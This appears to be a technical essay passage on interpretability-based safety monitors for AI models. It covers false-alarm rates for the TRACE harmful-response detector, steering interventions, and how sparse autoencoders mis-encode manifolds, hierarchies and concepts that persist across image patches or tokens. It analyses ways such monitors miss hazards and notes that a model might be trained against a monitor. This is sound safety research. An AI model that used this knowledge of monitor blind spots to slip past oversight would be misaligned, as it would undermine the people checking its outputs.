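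Every such test also assumes that nobody has trained the model against the monitor.

### False alarms when harm is rare

Applied to Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, TRACE detected 251 of 284 harmful responses (88.4 per cent) and flagged 65 of 1,441 safe ones (4.5 per cent), so 79 per cent of its 316 alarms were correct.

That figure depends on the test set, in which one response in six is harmful. Suppose that in actual use one response in 1,000 is harmful, and that both rates stay the same. Out of 100,000 responses, 100 are harmful and 99,900 are safe:

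| | Responses | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 88 |
| Safe | 99,900 | 4,506 |
| Total | 100,000 | 4,594 |

Of the 4,594 alarms, 88 (1.9 per cent) are correct. Stopping a response at every alarm would interrupt about 51 safe responses for each harmful one. The monitor could still be useful as a first filter, because a slower and more accurate check would then have to examine fewer than 5 per cent of all responses.

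For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to 0.09 per cent, about a fiftieth of the measured rate. WildGuard's 1,441 safe responses are too few to establish a rate that low, because they would produce only one or two false alarms on average. Even if the monitor raised no false alarms during testing, the test would have to include about 3,400 safe responses to give 95 per cent confidence that the true rate was that low.

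The false-alarm rate may also differ in ordinary use. The safe responses in WildGuard answer prompts from a safety benchmark, and Qwen3-8B refused about a quarter of those prompts. Questions about cooking might set off fewer false alarms, and questions at a hospital or a security firm might set off more. A monitor therefore needs testing on a large sample of the traffic it will handle. The AUROC can't replace this test because it doesn't depend on how common harm is. When harm is rare, even a detector with an AUROC of 0.976, like TRACE in this setting, can produce mostly false alarms.

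### Intervention tests

An edit along a labelled atom is good evidence for the label only if it is compared with edits of the same size along other atoms, such as random atoms or atoms for unrelated concepts. The tests of PaCE did not include random atoms, and SAFE-Dict's suppression test did not include atoms for unrelated concepts. If the label is right, only the edit along the labelled atom should affect the behaviour in question, and other behaviour should stay the same.

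TRACE includes an intervention, though Garg and colleagues did not design it to test the labels. When a token's activation belongs to a harmful entry, TRACE rotates the activation in the direction from that entry to the nearest benign one. For Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, this lowered the share of harmful responses from 87.3 to 30.6 per cent, while refusals on safe prompts rose only from 24.8 to 25.4 per cent.

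Garg and colleagues acknowledge that part of the fall may come from damage to the text. At the strength they chose, the edited validation responses were highly repetitive, with only about half of their three-word sequences distinct. The edits were also less selective than the refusal rates suggest, because TRACE changed at least one activation in 1,081 of the 1,441 safe responses. The published comparisons don't include rotation towards a randomly chosen entry, which would show how much the choice of a benign target contributes.

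TRACE normally edits an activation more strongly if its entry has a higher harmfulness score. When all harmful entries got the full edit instead, the share of harmful responses in the validation set fell further, from 41 to 17 per cent. But the number of safe responses that failed a basic check of text quality rose from 10 to 30 out of 200. SAFE-Dict showed a similar pattern when it weighted all concepts equally. In both systems, the scores mainly protect harmless behaviour, so a test that counts only prevented harm would not measure most of their benefit.

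## Concepts that do not fit one direction each

A coefficient is a single number, which is enough to record how strongly a concept such as gasoline is present in an activation. But some concepts also have a value, such as the day of the week, the year or the temperature. Others depend on one another. For example, every dog is an animal, and an object that fills one part of an image usually continues into the next. A dictionary with one independent direction per concept can't represent these values and dependencies, so its coefficients become misleading in ways that a better solver can't correct.

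### Days of the week on a circle

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents the seven days, in order, as equally spaced points on a circle of radius 1. Monday is at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at (0.62, −0.78). Tuesday and Sunday both have a dot product of 0.62 with Monday's direction, so the dot product doesn't distinguish them. Tilting the direction a little gives them different values, but then a slightly weaker mention of one day can give the same value as another day.

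Two coefficients that may be negative would be enough, because they could simply be the coordinates. With nonnegative coefficients, covering the circle takes at least three atoms. Here are the coefficients for four atoms pointing right, up, left and down, ignoring shrinkage:

| Day | Right | Up | Left | Down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0 | 0 |
| Wednesday | 0 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0 |
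| Thursday | 0 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Friday | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Saturday | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| Sunday | 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0.78 |

Each atom covers part of the circle, an arrangement called tiling. Someone who labels the "up" atom by its strongest activation will call it "Wednesday", but an alarm on that atom with a threshold of 0.6 will also go off for Tuesday. The "left" atom responds equally to Thursday and Friday, so either name would be wrong half the time.

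If the dictionary has seven atoms, one for each day of the week, the activation for each day has a coefficient of 1 on its own atom and 0 on the others. But an activation halfway between Friday and Saturday has a coefficient of 0.55 on each of those two atoms, which is too low to trigger the alarm for either day.

Steering has a similar problem. Adding one unit of the Wednesday direction to a Monday activation gives (0.78, 0.97), which points towards Tuesday and is 25 per cent longer than the activation for any day.

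In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for such manifolds, meaning low-dimensional curves or curved surfaces, in the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. They filled sentence templates with different days, ages, temperatures and colours, and the activations formed smooth curves and surfaces. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for one value to the average for the next, the model's output probabilities also changed gradually, which is evidence that the model uses these shapes.

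They then trained five types of sparse autoencoder on 500 million tokens and kept those that explained more than 85 per cent of the variance. They say an autoencoder captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of atoms can reproduce every point on it. They prove that this happens with an ideal solver if the reconstruction is accurate, some group of k atoms spans the k-dimensional space that contains the manifold, and the coherence is below 1/(2k − 1). The last condition is the earlier coherence bound, rearranged. For a circle, k is 2, so the coherence must be below one third.

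None of this happened in practice. For each manifold, Bhalla and colleagues added atoms one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved reconstruction. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of atoms exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies. They call this dilution, because the manifold is spread across many partly redundant atoms. For the manifold of calendar years, most autoencoders had some atoms that responded to the last digit, and were therefore active every ten years, and others that responded to the decade, so a label such as "1987" would fit neither kind.

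Tiling may also explain some of the disagreement between training runs. If the four atoms in the example turn by 45 degrees, they still cover the circle, but each has a cosine of only 0.71 with its old direction. Two runs could therefore learn different atoms even though both sets cover the circle.

### Reading atoms as a group

Adding up the coefficients was enough for "knife" and "blade". Here the sum of the four coefficients varies between 1 and 1.4 depending on the day of the week, and it doesn't identify the day. Adding up the atoms, each multiplied by its coefficient, works better. This gives a point in the plane whose distance from the origin measures how strongly a day is present and whose angle identifies the day.

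This requires knowing which atoms belong together, and their directions don't reveal it. In the example, neighbouring atoms are perpendicular and opposite ones have a cosine of −1. Bhalla and colleagues use the pattern of activity instead. They set sⱼ to 1 if atom j is active and to −1 if it is not, and fit an Ising model, which physicists developed for magnets:

p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ bⱼsⱼ)

Each bⱼ accounts for how often atom j is active. Jᵢⱼ is positive if atoms i and j are active together more often than the rest of the model would predict, and negative if they are active together less often. Atoms with a strong coupling of either sign go into the same group, since the atoms that tile a manifold may rarely be active together.

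In a test with three atoms each for colours, days and temperature, the Ising couplings separated the groups clearly, while cosine similarity did not. A simpler measure, the probability that one atom is active given that another is, worked about as well as the couplings. The test was easy because it used only nine atoms, chosen with the help of labels. Applied to a whole dictionary without labels, the Ising method recovered groups for temperature, colours and political bias, and also found one for the degree of measurement error in scientific text.

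Bhalla and colleagues call the grouping a workaround, because atoms that respond to several unrelated things make the groups less distinct. Grouping also makes the output harder to read. The user gets a group of atoms and a position within it instead of a list of weighted words, and somebody has to work out what the positions mean.

### What each encoder can detect

Depending on the encoder, even a concept that occupies one compact region may not get its own atom. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) studies the region of activation space in which a coefficient is positive. For ReLU and JumpReLU encoders, this region is everything on one side of a flat boundary, so an atom for these encoders can be specific to a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from all others.

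Suppose one neuron records temperature, with 0 for cold, 0.5 for warm and 1 for hot. A ReLU atom that reads this neuron with weight w and bias b cannot detect only "warm", however it is trained. Its output is zero for cold only if b ≤ 0, and zero for hot only if w + b ≤ 0. Averaging the two inequalities gives w/2 + b ≤ 0, so the output is also zero for warm.

TopK is more flexible because its atoms compete, but it works best for concepts that differ in angle. Its fixed k is also a poor fit for concepts that need different numbers of dimensions.

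Hindupur and colleagues designed an encoder, SpaDE, without these two restrictions. Each atom has a prototype wⱼ, a point in activation space, and its coefficient depends on how close the activation is to that point:

zⱼ = max(0, τ − λ‖h − wⱼ‖²)

For each activation, the encoder chooses τ so that the coefficients add up to 1. With λ = 4 and prototypes at 0, 0.5 and 1, an activation of 0.5 gets a coefficient of 1 on "warm" and 0 on the others. An activation of 0.6 gets 0.8 on "warm" and 0.2 on "hot". The number of active atoms can vary between inputs.

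In a synthetic test with clusters in two dimensions, the best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate from the rest, but at most 0.5 for one that no line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In a second test, with five clusters of between 6 and 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's dimension. On activations of the image model DINOv2 for ten classes of photographs, SpaDE had the most specific atoms for every class, with a perfect score for a few, including gas pumps.

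These tests assume that each input contains one concept. Otherwise, SpaDE's coefficients are hard to interpret, because they are shares of 1 and don't measure amounts. Suppose the only prototypes are "gasoline" at (1, 0) and "lit stove" at (0, 1), with λ = 1. Gasoline alone gets a coefficient of 1. Gasoline on a lit stove, at (1, 1), gets 0.5 on each atom, so an alarm with a threshold of 0.6 doesn't go off in the more dangerous case. An empty scene at (0, 0) also gets 0.5 on each, because it is equally far from both prototypes. Extra prototypes for "both" and "neither" would fix this, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of concepts.

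Hindupur and colleagues argue that every encoder makes assumptions about the shape of concepts, and they don't claim that SpaDE is the best encoder in general. Because of these assumptions, a missing atom is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

### "Dog" and "animal"

Absorption, in which a specific atom is used in place of a more general one, can also occur in dictionaries that aren't learned. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0, 0) and a dog has the activation (1, 0.75, 0). If the dictionary also has a "dog" atom in exactly the direction of that activation, "animal" gets a coefficient of zero, and an alarm based on the "animal" coefficient misses the dog.

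Nguyen and colleagues' hierarchical method replaces each atom with the difference between its concept and the parent concept. The atom for dogs holds only what distinguishes a dog from other animals, here the direction (0, 1, 0). The dog is now encoded as 1 × "animal" plus 0.75 × the difference, so the alarm for animals works again.

An ordinary solver can still choose the wrong atoms from this dictionary. Let "vehicle" be (0, 0, 1), and let the difference between trucks and other vehicles point along (0.6, 0.8, 0). The truck difference has a dot product of 1.2 with the dog's activation, compared with 1 for "animal" and 0.75 for the dog difference. Orthogonal matching pursuit therefore picks the truck difference first and "animal" second, then stops because the fit is exact. The resulting code describes the dog as an animal with the features that distinguish trucks from other vehicles.

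Hierarchical pursuit starts at the top and considers only the children of the concept it picked last:

1. Compare "animal" with "vehicle" and pick "animal".
2. Compare only the atoms below "animal" and pick the dog difference.
3. Refit the coefficients after each step, and stop at the bottom of the hierarchy or when the residual is small.

The truck difference has a sum of 1.4 in Tropp's condition, which breaks the guarantee for the flat search. The hierarchical search never considers the truck difference, because it did not pick "vehicle". In case it makes a wrong choice near the top of the hierarchy, the algorithm keeps several partial paths (up to 32 on ImageNet) and returns the one with the smallest residual.

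Nguyen and colleagues first tested hierarchical pursuit on a synthetic hierarchy of seven levels with 2,187 concepts at the bottom, where it had higher precision and recall than the flat version. It also recovered concepts better on CLIP embeddings of ImageNet, ImageNette and CIFAR-100 images. Its classification accuracy was about the same as that of other interpretable methods when training images were plentiful, and higher when they were scarce.

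The scoring favours the hierarchical method. The correct answer is the path from the top of the hierarchy to the image's class, and this method can only return paths. Even if it confuses two breeds of dog, it gets credit for most of the levels above them.

The evidence that CLIP has the required geometry is also weaker than it looks. Nguyen and colleagues found that the differences between children and their parents are nearly perpendicular to the parents, as the theory requires. But they compute each parent as the average of its children, so the dot products between a parent and its differences always sum to zero. The measurement still provides some evidence, because individual differences could deviate from perpendicular.

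The main limitation for a monitor is that the method returns a single path. A photograph of a dog in a truck needs two paths, and so does gasoline on a stove. The method also needs a good hierarchy, because errors in the hierarchy lead to wrong explanations. A difference between concepts also has no ready-made name, so Nguyen and colleagues had GPT-5 write descriptions. It described what separates a polar bear from other bears as "thick matte white fur blending with snow", which is informative but harder to check than a single word.

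### One object across many patches

Image models such as DINOv2 divide an image into small squares, called patches, and compute an activation for each. A sparse autoencoder decomposes each patch's activation separately. Shuffling the patches would leave its training objective unchanged, so the objective doesn't encourage neighbouring patches to use the same atoms. Mencattini and colleagues show that this amounts to assuming that the concepts in one patch are independent of those in the others. This assumption fails in DINOv2, where a patch's neighbours predict its activation better than randomly chosen patches from the same image do.

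As a result, one visual concept is split among different atoms. Each atom explains only parts of the object, so the map of its coefficients has holes where the object continues. If a gasoline can covers four patches in a row, the gasoline atom's coefficients might be 1, 0, 1 and 1. A monitor that reads only the second patch will not detect gasoline, and one that averages over the four patches will get 0.75.

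Mencattini and colleagues' remedy, Spatial-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part s, which neighbouring patches should share, and a local part for edges and small details. Training adds a penalty proportional to

Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖²

over pairs of neighbouring patches, where wᵢⱼ is the weight of the pair. With weights of 1, the coefficients 1, 0, 1, 1 cost 2, while 0.75 on all four patches costs nothing. The usual absolute-value penalty is 3 in both cases. A second penalty does the reverse for the local part and discourages it from being the same across neighbours.

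Experiments on synthetic data compared Spatial-SAE with standard autoencoders in 300 matched runs for each of four encoder types. Spatial-SAE identified the active concepts more accurately in every run with TopK, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, and in 85 per cent of the runs with ReLU. Its reconstructions were better in every JumpReLU run and worse in all the others.

One evaluation on DINOv2 compared the F1 score of the atom that best detects each class of object with that of a linear probe. With TopK, the atom's score rose from an average of 57.5% of the probe's to 65.4%. The best single atom therefore still detects classes much less well than a probe, as in the comparisons on language models.

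This design loses detail. The standard autoencoder explained 0.11 more of the variance in patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 more in those that change from patch to patch. Mencattini and colleagues consider this acceptable because concepts mostly cover larger regions. A safety monitor may also need to detect a small flame or the edge of a blade. The encoder computes the smooth part of a patch's code entirely from the neighbouring patches, so a hazard that fills only one patch can appear only in the local part. The two parts use separate atoms, so a user may have to watch two atoms for the same hazard.

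### Concepts that persist across tokens

The same problem arises in text. If a story introduces a gasoline can and then calls it "it" for several sentences, gasoline remains relevant, but an autoencoder decomposes each token separately. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual objective treats the codes of different tokens as independent and assumes that the number of active concepts follows the same distribution throughout a text.

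Their measurements contradict both assumptions. The activations of the preceding 500 tokens can account for up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current token's activation. Activations also occupy more dimensions later in a text, as context accumulates. A TopK autoencoder with a fixed k may therefore allow enough active atoms for the first sentence but too few for the tenth. Lubana and colleagues prove that when the limit on active atoms is too low for the local geometry, even neighbouring activations get different sets of atoms. In a monitor, the gasoline coefficient could drop to zero from one token to the next even though the story has hardly changed.

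An alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into two parts. An attention layer estimates the part predictable from context by computing a weighted combination of earlier tokens. A standard sparse encoder then decomposes the rest, the novel part. Trained on a billion activations of Gemma 2 2B, the method explained about as much variance as the best standard autoencoder (0.79 for both on web text).

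To see what each code captures, Lubana and colleagues separated the activations into components that change slowly and quickly over a text, and measured how similar each code was to them, with 1 as the maximum:

| Code | Slow component | Fast component |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU autoencoder | 0.37 | 0.54 |
| TopK autoencoder | 0.35 | 0.54 |
| Temporal, predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Temporal, novel part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

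In 50 stories that GPT-5 wrote with clear breaks between events, the predictable code stayed similar within an event and changed at the breaks. Standard codes showed little similarity even within an event. In chat transcripts, only the predictable code clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's.

Some of this smoothness is built in, because any weighted average of earlier tokens changes slowly, so a running average of ordinary coefficients might show part of the same effect. Better evidence comes from an intervention experiment in which the model read a long random walk through a network of nine linked words and learned which words follow which. Replacing the predictable code's representation of the current word with its representation of another word changed the model's next-word predictions as expected for four of the nine words, and no other code did this.

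The added continuity makes the output less readable. The predictable code is dense, with no limit on the number of active atoms, so it gives no short list of concepts. The novel code is sparse, and the usual methods can label its atoms, but it mainly records what has just changed. The gasoline atom may be active when the can first appears and then stop being active, while the predictable code, which has no readable labels, carries the information that gasoline is still there. A monitor would have to store the first mention or use a probe trained on the predictable code.
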